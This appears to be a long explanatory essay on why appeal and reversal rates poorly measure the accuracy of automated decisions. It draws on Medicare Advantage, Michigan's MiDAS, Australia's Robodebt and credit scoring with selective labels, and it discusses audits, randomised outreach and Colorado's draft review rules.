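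KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned an average of 67% of appealed denials in 2025. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 80.7%, because it covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests. KFF also weighted the average by the number of people each insurer covers, so an insurer with few appeals can have a large influence on it.

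The newer figures can't give bounds, because insurers only have to publish percentages. An insurer reporting that 0% of appeals succeeded might have rejected thousands or received none. In 2026 the federal agency that runs Medicare proposed requiring the counts as well. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as artificial intelligence, which would bring the figures closer to measuring automated decisions.

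The rules of an appeal can also affect the reversal rate. In 2025 the largest insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace, both well below the 67% in Medicare Advantage. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general, cited by KFF, has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. If so, part of the gap comes from better reviews of wrong denials (a higher r_w), so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the original denials in Medicare Advantage were worse.

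### An old problem in courts and welfare offices

Lawyers and economists knew about this problem long before automated decisions were common. Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, argued in the 1970s that appeals are a poor way to control the quality of welfare decisions because claimants choose whether to appeal. An agency that relies on appeals to find its mistakes learns only about those affecting people who were willing and able to appeal. It learns almost nothing about people it wrongly approved, who have no reason to object. Mashaw therefore wanted agencies to treat accuracy as a management task and check their own decisions.

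Mashaw's *How Much of What Quality?*, a later comment on Social Security hearings, reports that federal courts reversed or sent back nearly half of the benefit denials that claimants took to them, and that individual hearing judges granted widely varying shares of claims. Mashaw wrote that a neutral observer might see a system "wildly out of control". The court figure does not show how often denials were wrong, because the courts saw only the denials that claimants had pursued that far, and a court that sends a case back has not necessarily decided that the claimant should win.

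*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) gives the best-known account of why cases that reach a court are unusual. Two sides normally settle if they agree about who is likely to win, because settling saves them the cost of a trial. If $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $30,000 more in total than settling, both can gain from a settlement unless the plaintiff rates her chance of winning more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant does. In a clear case, she might put her chance at 95% and he might put it at 90%, so they settle. In a close case, she might put it at 70% and he might put it at 35%, so they go to court. The trials are then mostly close cases, and plaintiffs could win about half of them whether they are right in a fifth of all disputes or in four-fifths.

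The general point has held up better than the 50% prediction. Klerman and Lee write in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that nearly all models of litigation, and a large body of evidence, support the view that litigated disputes are not a random sample. They add that most other models don't support the 50% prediction. The size of the selection effect is also debatable. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) finds that settlements and court awards in New York had very similar distributions, which could mean that selection matters little there, but it also shows that models with selection can fit the same data.

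Review on request differs from a lawsuit because the applicant alone decides whether to ask, so there is no particular reason to expect a reversal rate of 50%. But an organisation can remove strong cases from its figures by conceding them early. If the lender's telephone staff correct 200 of the 300 wrong refusals before anyone logs a request for review, reviewers receive 100 wrong refusals and 450 right ones, and the reversal rate drops from 42% to about 25%. Those 200 customers get quicker and probably better service, but the algorithm is no more accurate than before.

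Outsiders may see an even smaller selection of cases. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), which compares published and unpublished employment discrimination cases, warns that generalising from appealed cases is hazardous when they are a tiny and unrepresentative part of all disputes.

### When Michigan checked the cases nobody had appealed

Organisations rarely review decisions that nobody challenged. Michigan did this for the fraud findings of MiDAS, its automated unemployment system, so the evidence from appeals can be compared with the unchallenged cases.

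The 93% error rate mentioned earlier was an interim result from 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The state's final review, reported in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
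|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these percentages mean that the state reversed about 70% of the findings.

Only 4,955 other cases from the period, about 7% of the total, had been resolved through appeals, and judges upheld 8% of the fraud findings that reached them. From these two figures alone, the error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 99%. Applying the judges' 92% reversal rate to all the findings would have overestimated the error rate, but it would have been much closer than assuming that people who didn't appeal were guilty.

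The people who appealed may have had somewhat stronger cases than those who did not. But according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the 92% includes findings that judges reversed, dismissed or sent back to the agency. The agency also notes that people often present new facts at a hearing. So there would be a gap between the two groups even if their cases had been equally strong at the start.

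Findings that an investigator had handled were wrong 44% of the time, which is terrible, but still about half the error rate of the computer's own findings. The difference is some evidence that human involvement helped. However, the state did not assign cases to investigators at random, and the computer may have sent them cases that were different to begin with.

How often the system is wrong also depends on what counts as an error. According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases the computer was right that the person had been overpaid but wrong that they had intended to commit fraud. That mistake was serious because a fraud finding could bring penalties of up to four times the original amount.

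Appeals did produce warning signs while the system was running. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge exceeded 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17. The agency stopped letting the computer make fraud findings that August. Another warning sign did not depend on anyone filing an appeal. Michigan Public reports that the state fund holding penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

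### Robodebt and the rulings nobody acted on

The Australian government lost case after case over its automated welfare debts but continued the scheme, known as Robodebt. Robodebt took a person's total earnings over six or twelve months from tax records and spread them evenly across every fortnight. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight. The system would calculate that she owed money, even though she had truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits.

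*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) puts the number of unfounded debts at 794,000, raised against 526,000 people. About one in 2,000 of these debts reached the independent tribunal that heard welfare appeals.

The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the royal commission on the scheme counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that the debt was accurate, because the department had used averaging, and 114 in which it accepted the averaging. The reversal rate was therefore about 79%, close to the figure for Medicare Advantage.

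The two rates are similar, but the Robodebt debts had no legal basis, so e is 100%. The formula then reduces to R = r_w, because there are no correct decisions to appeal or to reverse by mistake. The 79% therefore measures only how often tribunal members spotted the problem. The commission found that the 114 decisions accepting averaging had not considered the relevant law.

Hundreds of defeats changed little, partly because few people could see them. The tribunal's first level held its hearings in private and did not publish its decisions. Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member in 2017, counts about 210 first-level rulings that the scheme was unlawful. The government appealed none of them, since an appeal would have led to a public hearing. Carney adds in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the government did not tell all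 the tribunal's members about these rulings or mention them in later cases.

The government also acted much like the defendant in Priest and Klein's account who settles the cases he expects to lose. When the first test case was about to reach the Federal Court in May 2019, the government cancelled the debt, which left the court with nothing to decide. A second case succeeded that November, partly because the government would not agree to pay interest on money it had taken.

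The department seems to have treated each ruling as one lost case among many. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch had not read an important 2017 decision against the scheme. She told the royal commission that her staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

Nobody had labelled the Robodebt cases, so to count them for the commission, staff had to search the files by hand for people whose recorded earnings were suspiciously identical from one fortnight to the next. Staff could not feasibly do the same for the department's internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people asked for one and gave up after losing. The department could not have calculated a reversal rate for the scheme while it was running.

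The tribunal was also far too slow to keep up with the scheme. The department had calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand, while the automated system raised 20,000 a week. People had to complete two internal reviews before they could reach the tribunal, and according to Carney, the department often delayed the formal decision they needed to apply.

### What reversals are good for

A single reversal can reveal more than the reversal rate if the reviewer records the reason for it. When a tribunal member held that an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, the reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging. The department needed to search its records for other debts calculated the same way, which it could do without knowing how representative the appellant was.

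A lender can sort its reversals in a similar way. Of the 315 in the example, perhaps 180 came from missing documents, 90 from someone else's debt and 45 from the algorithm's treatment of severance pay. These proportions don't show how common each error is among all refusals, since people notice some errors more readily than others. But the lender now knows that all three exist, and it can look for other refused applicants with severance pay and correct their cases without waiting for them to ask. The list will still omit errors that no applicant can detect.

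A high reversal rate is also a useful warning. When careful reviewers reverse most of the decisions they see, those decisions were probably wrong or incomplete, and the organisation should check whether the unreviewed ones are similar, as they were in Michigan. It should look at the number of reversals as well as the percentage. Three reversals out of four requests may be chance, while 380,000 overturned denials are a serious matter even if the other 3.6 million were correct. To learn how often unchallenged decisions are wrong, the organisation has to review a random sample of them.

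A high reversal rate is much stronger evidence of a faulty system than a low rate is of an accurate one. A low rate can mean that the algorithm is accurate, that wrongly refused applicants did not ask for a review, or that reviewers repeat the algorithm's decision. The Polish job centres mentioned earlier rarely made corrections, but few people would take that as proof that the profiles were right.

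Australia has since tried to get officials to act on what reviewers find. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agencies identify significant tribunal decisions and report them to senior staff, and that the tribunal publish important ones. A new tribunal replaced the old one in 2024. Its president can refer a systemic problem to the responsible department, which has three months to report what it has done.

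The results so far are mixed. In 2024 the old tribunal found that the department had apparently assigned a person's earnings to the wrong fortnights, and the department suspended recovery of other debts that might contain the same mistake. The new tribunal made this its first referral. But since April 2022 another automated system had been cancelling unemployment payments in ways that did not comply with the law, and according to Carney the tribunal neither detected this nor referred it to anyone.

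## What happens when fallback results are used to adjust the system?

A lender with a year of fallback results will want to use them to improve its algorithm, but they show repayment only for applicants whom the algorithm refused and loan officers then approved. If most of these applicants repaid, the algorithm may be too strict, though the lender doesn't know whether the others it refused would have repaid.

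### Nobody sees how a refused applicant would have repaid

Statisticians call this problem selective labels, where a "label" is a known outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while advising a microlending company that was considering machine learning. When the algorithm would have refused someone whom a loan officer had approved, he could look up whether the borrower repaid. He couldn't do this for people whom the officer had refused and the algorithm would have approved, because they never received a loan.

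When an algorithm makes the first decision, it approves everyone who scores above a cut-off. Below the cut-off, the lender learns only about applicants whom a human approved.

The default rate among approved borrowers can differ greatly from the rate among all applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses a 2012 sample of 53,367 loans issued and 337,277 applications rejected by LendingClub, an American online lender. About 16% of the borrowers defaulted. If LendingClub had lent to every applicant, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%.

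### Moving the cut-off

Suppose 1,000 applicants score just below a lender's cut-off, and 25% of them would default if given loans. Some ask for a review, and loan officers approve 100 who bring good extra documents, such as a permanent employment contract. Only 8% of these default. The lender treats the 100 as typical and lowers the cut-off so that the algorithm approves everyone in this range. Of the next 1,000 such applicants, 250 default, about three times the 80 the lender expected.

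If the lender earns $150 on each repaid loan and loses $600 on each default, it breaks even at a default rate of 20%. It expected to earn $90,000 from the new customers but loses $37,500.

The loan officers did their job well. They chose applicants based on documents the algorithm doesn't see. The new cut-off lets in people with the same scores but without such documents.

A fallback pool of poor risks causes the opposite mistake. Suppose only 15% of the 1,000 would default, so the lender could earn $37,500 by approving them all. But those who ask for a review are mostly poor risks, and 30% of those the officers approve default. The lender may think its cut-off is too lenient and raise it. It could check this against the repayment records of customers just above the cut-off, but those records can't show that it should have lowered the cut-off.

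A lender finds out that it has approved too many applicants when the new customers default, but it may never find out that it has rejected too many, because nobody defaults on a loan they didn't get. A lender that makes both mistakes equally often will therefore tend to correct only the first and become too strict over time.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example of how retraining can mislead. The model in the example accepts only one kind of case, and every accepted case has the outcome the model predicts. Retraining on these cases alone pushes the model's single weight to the highest value allowed, because the data include no case that the model predicted wrongly.

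### A Belgian mail-order company

The cut-off example is hypothetical, but a Belgian company that sold goods on credit had this kind of data. Verstraeten and Van den Poel (2003), in *The Impact of Sample Bias on Consumer Credit Scoring Performance and Profitability*, studied its orders from July 2000 to February 2002. The company scored every order automatically, and fixed rules also sent some orders to staff, who could overrule the score. This staff review was escalation because customers did not ask for it.

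The score rejected 5,471 orders, and staff approved 2,009 of them. Of the orders staff approved, 5.33% ended in default, compared with 1.75% of the orders that the score had accepted. So the score identified riskier customers, but rejecting them may have been a mistake. Verstraeten and Van den Poel report that a defaulter cost the company only about 2.58 times what it earned from a customer who paid. At that ratio, lending is profitable on average as long as fewer than about 28% of customers default.

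The company could not tell from its records whether it should accept everyone, although a manager could easily have concluded that it should. Staff had reviewed and turned down 3,228 of the other 3,462 rejected orders, and accepting all 3,462 would have lost money if more than 28% of them had defaulted.

The researchers used the 2,009 orders to represent everything the score rejected. They concluded that knowing the outcome of every rejected order would have raised profits by about 1% at most. That estimate may be too low if staff picked the safest orders. In a second test, the researchers treated 6,833 borderline orders with known outcomes as if the company had rejected them too, so the orders picked by staff made up less than a quarter of the rejected group. The estimated gain rose to about 3%, though part of the increase probably came from the larger number of rejections.

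### Guessing the missing outcomes

Since the 1970s, credit analysts have tried to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. Testing these estimates requires a lender that has made loans to people it would normally refuse.

Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, used data from a lender that accepted almost all applicants for a time in 1997 and recorded which ones it would normally have refused. They also considered hypothetical lenders with stricter and more lenient standards. For each, they built a model from the applicants that lender would have accepted and measured how many people the model correctly classified as good or bad payers.

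| Applicants the lender accepts | Accuracy when tested on accepted applicants | Accuracy when tested on all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Safest 20% | 89.3% | 70.2% |
| Safest 40% | 83.4% | 70.6% |
| Safest 60% | 79.2% | 72.0% |
| Safest 80% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Everyone | 73.7% | 73.7% |

The strictest lender would have thought its model was right 89% of the time, when the true figure was 70%. Yet building the model from accepted applicants alone did fairly little harm. Under the lender's actual rules, such a model ranked a good payer above a bad one 78.2% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a model built from all applicants. An earlier paper by Banasik, Crook and Thomas used the same data and also found little room for improvement.

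So a lender may rank applicants quite well but badly misjudge how many would default, and therefore set the cut-off in the wrong place. Crook and Banasik concluded that the most useful thing to know is the share of bad payers among all applicants.

One popular correction, reweighting, can't supply that figure. It gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones. In the cut-off example, each of the 100 applicants approved on review would count as ten people, so their 8 defaults would become 80, which repeats the lender's original error. In Crook and Banasik's tests, reweighting often made predictions slightly worse. Another method uses the model built from accepted applicants to guess the outcomes of the rest, and they called it "both useless and harmless".

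Newer methods do somewhat better. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data on small loans in Spain from the lender Monedo, which had approved 1,967 applications at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the normal way.

One training method leaves out the refused applicants who are most and least like the accepted ones. A simple model then guesses outcomes for the remaining applicants it is most confident about, and a more powerful model learns from these guesses and the real outcomes. If the lender Monedo had used the resulting model to approve the safest 20% to 40% of applicants, about 22.1% of its loans would have gone badly, instead of 23.9% with a model that ignored refused applicants.

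Kozodoi and colleagues gained more from improving how they tested a model than from improving how they trained it. They gave refused applicants random outcomes, with probabilities based on the applicants' old scores, and averaged the results over many draws. This reduced the typical error in predicting the share of bad loans from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. They estimate that a lender choosing how many people to approve would earn about $29 more on an average loan of $375 with better testing, and about $3 more with better training. These estimates assume that the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes.

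They also simulated staff who overrule the score using information the model lacks, as reviewers in a fallback channel often do. Their testing method became less accurate but still beat ignoring the refused applicants. Once staff overruled more than about a fifth of the decisions, an older technique that models approval and repayment together predicted better than their training method.

None of these methods can recover information that the data don't contain. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. Its author helped publish a correction for the refused applicants in 2013, and now finds that the data cannot identify what that correction was supposed to correct. The paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that when a lender repeatedly retrains its model, reject inference can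 raise overall accuracy while the model misses far more of the cases it is meant to find.

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the general problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. One of their examples is bail, where a court can't learn whether a defendant would fail to appear unless a judge releases him. Their method, contraction, uses differences in how lenient decision-makers are.

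For instance, two loan officers might each receive 100 similar applicants. The lenient officer approves 90, and the strict one approves 70, of whom 6 default. To test an algorithm, the lender takes the lenient officer's 90 and removes the 20 that the algorithm considers riskiest. If only 4 of the remaining 70 defaulted, the algorithm did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. The lender doesn't have to guess whether refused applicants would have defaulted, but it learns nothing about those the lenient officer refused. In a fallback channel, it also learns nothing about people who never asked for a review.

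Later work has clarified what a lender can and can't learn. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) shows how to run a randomised trial in which people decide with or without an algorithm's advice. As D'Amour explains, the trial can measure the difference between these two groups even though some outcomes are unknown. For an algorithm that decides alone, the trial gives only a range of possible values, because nobody knows the outcomes for people whom the humans refuse but the algorithm would accept. In the cut-off example, these are the 900 applicants without a successful review. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also reaches only partial answers when the human decision-maker has information that the algorithm lacks.

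*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if experts always refuse a certain kind of case, the data will never include an outcome for it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) therefore proposes learning from experts' decisions as well as from outcomes. The method worked well in most of the paper's simulations, but it requires experts whose decisions are worth copying.

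### Reviewers' decisions as the correct answers

An organisation that retrains its algorithm on review results often has to treat the reviewer's decision as the correct answer, because an upheld refusal produces no other evidence. In the earlier example, 750 people ask for a review, and 300 of them were wrongly refused. If reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong refusals, 30 good applicants remain in the data as examples of people to refuse. If stigma halves the reversal rate to 45%, that number rises to 165.

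The algorithm can then extend the reviewers' harsher treatment to people who never asked for a human. If applicants with short credit histories ask more often, and reviewers treat everyone who asks more harshly, the retrained algorithm may learn to give lower scores to applicants with short credit histories in general. Automation bias also distorts the data. When reviewers copy the algorithm's decisions, those decisions enter the training data as if they were independent judgments, and the next version will look very accurate when the lender compares it with the reviewers' decisions.

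Good evidence supports parts of this process. When Kozodoi and colleagues labelled every refused applicant as a bad payer, the share of bad loans among those the new model would approve rose from 23.9% to 31.4%. Overruling the machine can also produce bad labels. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. But no well-known study has followed stigma from a reviewer's decision into a retrained lending model, so that step is an inference.

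Past decisions can influence some systems without any retraining. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested language models that decide whether to approve a request after seeing three earlier cases. Changing only the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by 39 percentage points. Four of the seven models showed this kind of effect, and an instruction reduced it but did not remove it. When the recorded decisions contradicted the answer a human had given for the new request, agreement with that answer fell by about 19 points. If an organisation stores its reviewers' decisions as precedents for such a model, the model could repeat their mistakes the same day.

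### When the likeliest complainants leave

Fallback channels can also affect the complaints an organisation receives about its automated system. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people respond to a declining service by leaving (exit) or by trying to improve it (voice). He defined voice as "any attempt at all to change, rather than to escape from" a bad situation (quoted by Helper).

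Exit can weaken voice if the people who care most leave first. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts Hirschman's example of the Nigerian railways, which performed poorly even though they had to compete with trucks. The businesses most likely to complain had switched to trucks. The railways were state-owned and subsidised, so their managers didn't worry much about the lost revenue. Hirschman thought a public school could suffer in the same way if the parents who cared most about quality moved their children to private schools.

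An opt-out could reduce complaints about an automated lending system without fixing the fault that causes them. Suppose the system has 10,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are alert and confident, and a fault affects 5% of each group. If 40% of the affected alert customers complain and 2% of the other affected customers do, the lender receives 20 + 9 = 29 complaints. If 800 of the alert customers then opt out, the fault affects 460 people instead of 500, but the lender receives only 4 + 9 = 13 complaints. A manager might well think that the system had improved, even though the fault still affects 5% of the remaining customers.

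This application of Hirschman's argument is an inference, because the evidence for his argument comes from customers who can switch companies. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, found considerable support for his conjecture in data on complaints about local telephone services. However, their theoretical model does not predict whether more competition leads to more or fewer complaints.

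People who opt out of an algorithm also differ from the Nigerian shippers because they remain customers of the same organisation. Each one takes up a loan officer's time, which gives the lender a reason to notice when many more people opt out. If the share opting out rises from 2% to 10% in the month after a new model is introduced, the rise is a warning, perhaps an earlier one than complaints would have been. The loan officers can also ask people why they opted out. The warning is weaker if the rise has another cause, such as a shorter wait for a human. It may also never reach the people who maintain the algorithm if a separate department handles the opt-outs.

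## How can a fallback be fair to its users and still give a reliable signal?

A fallback channel corrects mistakes most efficiently when only the people the machine has misjudged ask for a human, but its figures are then least representative of all decisions. An organisation therefore also needs to review some decisions regardless of who asks.

### Audit a random sample

Suppose the lender with 10,000 refusals a year picks 400 of them at random and gives each a full human review. If reviewers find that 40 were wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 7% and 13%. The lender could say only that the rate lay between 3% and 96% if it relied on requests alone. At $150 a review, the audit costs $60,000, and the 40 people wrongly refused get their loans.

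Reviewers' mistakes can do more damage than a small sample. If they reverse 90% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones, as in the earlier example, they will reverse 72 of the 400, or 18%. A larger sample would give the same misleading answer more precisely. The lender can correct for this if it knows how accurate its reviewers are. With A as the share they reverse in the audit, the error rate is

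e = (A − r_r) / (r_w − r_r)

which here is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. To learn the two reversal rates, the lender can slip in files whose right answer it already knows. These files need to be about as difficult as real ones. The correction widens the margin of error to nearly 5 points, even if the lender knows the reviewers' accuracy exactly.

Auditors also have to contact the applicants, because a file containing somebody else's debt looks correct until someone asks the applicant about it. Suppose 120 of the 400 never reply, and reviewers find 28 errors among the other 280. The error rate for the whole sample could then be anywhere from 7% to 37%. A few more calls to people who haven't replied may help more than adding new people to the sample.

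The audit should include approvals, since hardly anyone contests them. But a borrower who could lose her loan through the audit has little reason to cooperate, so the lender should decide beforehand to honour the approvals it examines.

Michigan's review of unappealed fraud findings came close to this design, although it covered nearly all the cases instead of a sample. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq suggests frequent audits as one answer to automation bias, because the people affected may be "too erratic and uncertain a safeguard". In Britain, an audit could only supplement review on request, because spot checks don't satisfy the legal duty to provide that review.

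### Offer help at random

An audit can show how many people the algorithm misjudges, but it can't show what would get more of them to ask for a review. The lender can find out by offering help to a random group. Suppose 1,000 refused applicants get the usual notice, and staff phone another 1,000 to explain the refusal and help with a request. If reviewers make no mistakes, the results might look like this:

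| | Usual notice | Offer of help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for review | 75 | 205 | 130 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Share of requests with merit | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Requests from shift workers | 10 | 50 | 40 |

The calls went to randomly chosen people, so the two groups should be alike on average. The last column therefore describes the people who ask only when somebody helps them. About 31% of them work shifts, compared with 13% of those who ask without help. The lender now knows what kinds of people are normally missing, but it can't tell which individuals in the second group would not have asked without help.

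The missing people have somewhat weaker cases, so the usual notice produces advantageous selection here. The calls still more than double the number of mistakes corrected, but they lower the reversal rate from 40% to 34%, so a manager who watched only that rate might cancel them.

The comparison is less reliable if a call discourages people who would otherwise have asked, perhaps by convincing them that the refusal was right. It also leaves out people who ignore the call, but an audit of refusals covers them too. If the audit finds that about 100 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong, then the usual notice gets 30% of the mistakes corrected, and the offer of help gets 70% corrected.

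A lender that can afford only 1,000 calls has to leave some applicants out. A lottery is a fair way to choose who gets a call, though helping only half the applicants may seem unfair. If the calls work, the lender should offer them to everyone.

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 30,000 older Americans who were probably eligible for food benefits but not enrolled. Over nine months, 6% of those who heard nothing enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent information and 18% of those also offered help. The people who enrolled because of the information or help had higher incomes and were less sick than those who enrolled without it. After the American Social Security offices closed, by contrast, the people who dropped out were disproportionately those who would have qualified. Each organisation will probably have to test its own channel,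 since the people who don't use it could have weaker or stronger cases than those who do.

### Hide how the case arrived

A reviewer can't hold a request against an applicant if he doesn't know she made one. The lender can put requested reviews, audited cases and cases the software referred into a single queue without labels. If the queue includes audited approvals, the reviewer can't be sure that the algorithm refused the applicant. With 750 requests, 400 audited refusals and 400 audited approvals, about a quarter of the files would be approvals. Mixing the files also makes the audited cases easier to compare with the requested reviews, because the same reviewers judge both without knowing which is which.

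The main objection is that a reviewer needs to know why somebody disagrees. The man living on severance pay looks as if he has no income until he explains himself. Complete concealment would also conflict with draft rules for Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require that people be able to explain why they want a review and supply evidence. The reviewer would then have to use the request to work out what kind of review could change the outcome.

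A lender can still conceal a lot from the reviewer. It can ask everyone whose file enters the queue, including people in the audit, whether anything is wrong or missing. Every file may then contain an explanation, so an explanation no longer shows that someone complained. The reviewer reads the file and the evidence and records a first judgment before seeing the machine's score and reasons or any specific challenge to them. He then sees these and makes a final decision. If he wanted to approve the loan and changes his mind after seeing the score, the record shows it.

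Colorado has considered rewarding a similar practice in original decisions. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets out two possible tests for whether software materially influenced a decision. Under the first, a business can cite an independent judgment that the decision-maker recorded before the software's output became available. The second depends on whether the decision-maker independently analysed other substantial information. The first is much easier to check because it can rely on a timestamp rather than a claim of independent thought.

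Laboratory evidence gives some support for having reviewers decide before they see the score. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice, including one in which they made an initial decision without it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, but participants disliked the most effective ones. Busy reviewers may dislike them too, and enter a careless first judgment just to see the score.

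Concealment can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) studied French employers who had volunteered to receive anonymous résumés and were randomly assigned to receive either those or standard ones. Employers who received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. One explanation is that employers who knew a candidate's background made allowances for weaknesses such as career gaps. A sympathetic reviewer might do the same for someone who had trouble with an online form. A lender should test concealment before adopting it, and the experiment with identical files described earlier would be a good way to do so.

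### Ask everyone at the start

The lender could reduce suspicion of people who leave the normal process by asking every applicant to choose between an algorithm and a loan officer, with neither preselected. Applicants would need to know how each option works to choose sensibly. Three American advocacy groups, EPIC, Consumer Federation of America, and Fairplay, asked Colorado for a similar disclosure in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026). They want a business to tell anyone who opts out of data processing how it will make the decision instead.

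An active choice could be expensive. If 22% of applicants chose a human, as in the Philippine hiring experiment, a lender with 10,000 applications a month would need loan officers to review 2,200 of them. Officers could also still infer something about applicants from their choice. To prevent this, the lender could add a third option, "no preference", and randomly assign the people who pick it to the algorithm or an officer. Officers then can't tell whether an applicant asked for a human, and the lender can compare how the algorithm and the officers treat similar people. People who chose the algorithm would still need a way to ask for a review if it refused them.

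Waiting times also affect who chooses the fallback. If the algorithm answers in a minute and a loan officer takes three weeks, the people who choose the officer will mostly be those who can wait. The White House blueprint said that human alternatives should not be unreasonably burdensome compared with the automated system. The lender could delay the algorithm's answers to match the officers' pace, but thousands of people would then wait for no benefit to themselves. Hiring more officers is better. If a gap remains, the lender can vary the wait at random to measure how many people it deters.

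When someone requests a review after a refusal, Colorado's draft gives the business 10 days to acknowledge the request and 45 to finish the review. The business must put the decision on hold in the meantime "where possible". This would help a tenant whose landlord won't renew her lease, because she could stay in her home during the review. It can't do much for a job applicant if the employer has already hired someone else.

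Lenders and consumer groups both recognise this problem but draw different conclusions. The American Financial Services Association, which represents consumer lenders, argues in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) that a shop can't keep a credit purchase open for 45 days, and wants Colorado to reconsider the hold. EPIC, Consumer Federation of America, and Fairplay argue that a business shouldn't usually get 60 days to correct a violation, because the job or flat will probably be gone by then. For decisions like these, a slow review may reveal a mistake too late to help the person who reported it.

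### Give reviewers authority and new evidence

Under Colorado's draft, the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Upper management must not steer the reviewer, and the business must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The reviewer must also justify the decision in writing, whether it upholds or reverses the refusal. This removes the incentive to agree with the computer, which the Polish job centres created by requiring a justification only from clerks who disagreed with it.

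AFSA objects to separate reporting lines, which it says could require new management structures of little benefit to consumers. AFSA would let any qualified person with enough authority do the review. It also worries that a ban on using automated decision-making technology in reviews might cover tools that merely collect documents. That seems unlikely, since the Colorado Department of Law notes that the law's definition of the technology excludes tools used solely to organise or summarise information for human review.

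A more serious objection is that human discretion may itself be unfair. AFSA points out that a lender can test an automated model for discrimination and apply it consistently, while people who override it may treat similar applicants differently. Evidence on American judges who overruled risk scores gives this argument some support, although the industry has an interest in making it. A lender can check whether its reviewers are consistent by giving several of them the same files and comparing their answers.

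New evidence often makes a review worthwhile, as two examples in Colorado's draft show. In one, a landlord's system counts rule violations against a tenant but has no record that an investigation cleared her of some of them. She sends proof, and the reviewer has to consider it. In the other, a shop's system refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low, and closes the case. If the score was low because of somebody else's debt, the review has upheld a wrong refusal.

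The customer could ask the business to correct the data instead. If the business got the data from someone else and has no documents to support them, her statement that they are wrong is enough under the draft. AFSA objects that lenders would then have to reconsider applications because of unsupported claims. It would prefer that lenders send the customer to the credit bureau or have a reasonable time to investigate. An unsupported statement is a poor screen, because someone who does owe the money can make it just as easily. But a customer sent to a credit bureau may give up or fail to get the data corrected, so giving the lender a short deadline to investigate seems like the better compromise.

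The draft also says that a full reversal indicates a meaningful review. AFSA is right to object, because a careless reviewer can reverse a correct decision. A business could also reverse more refusals to look conscientious, without examining them any better.

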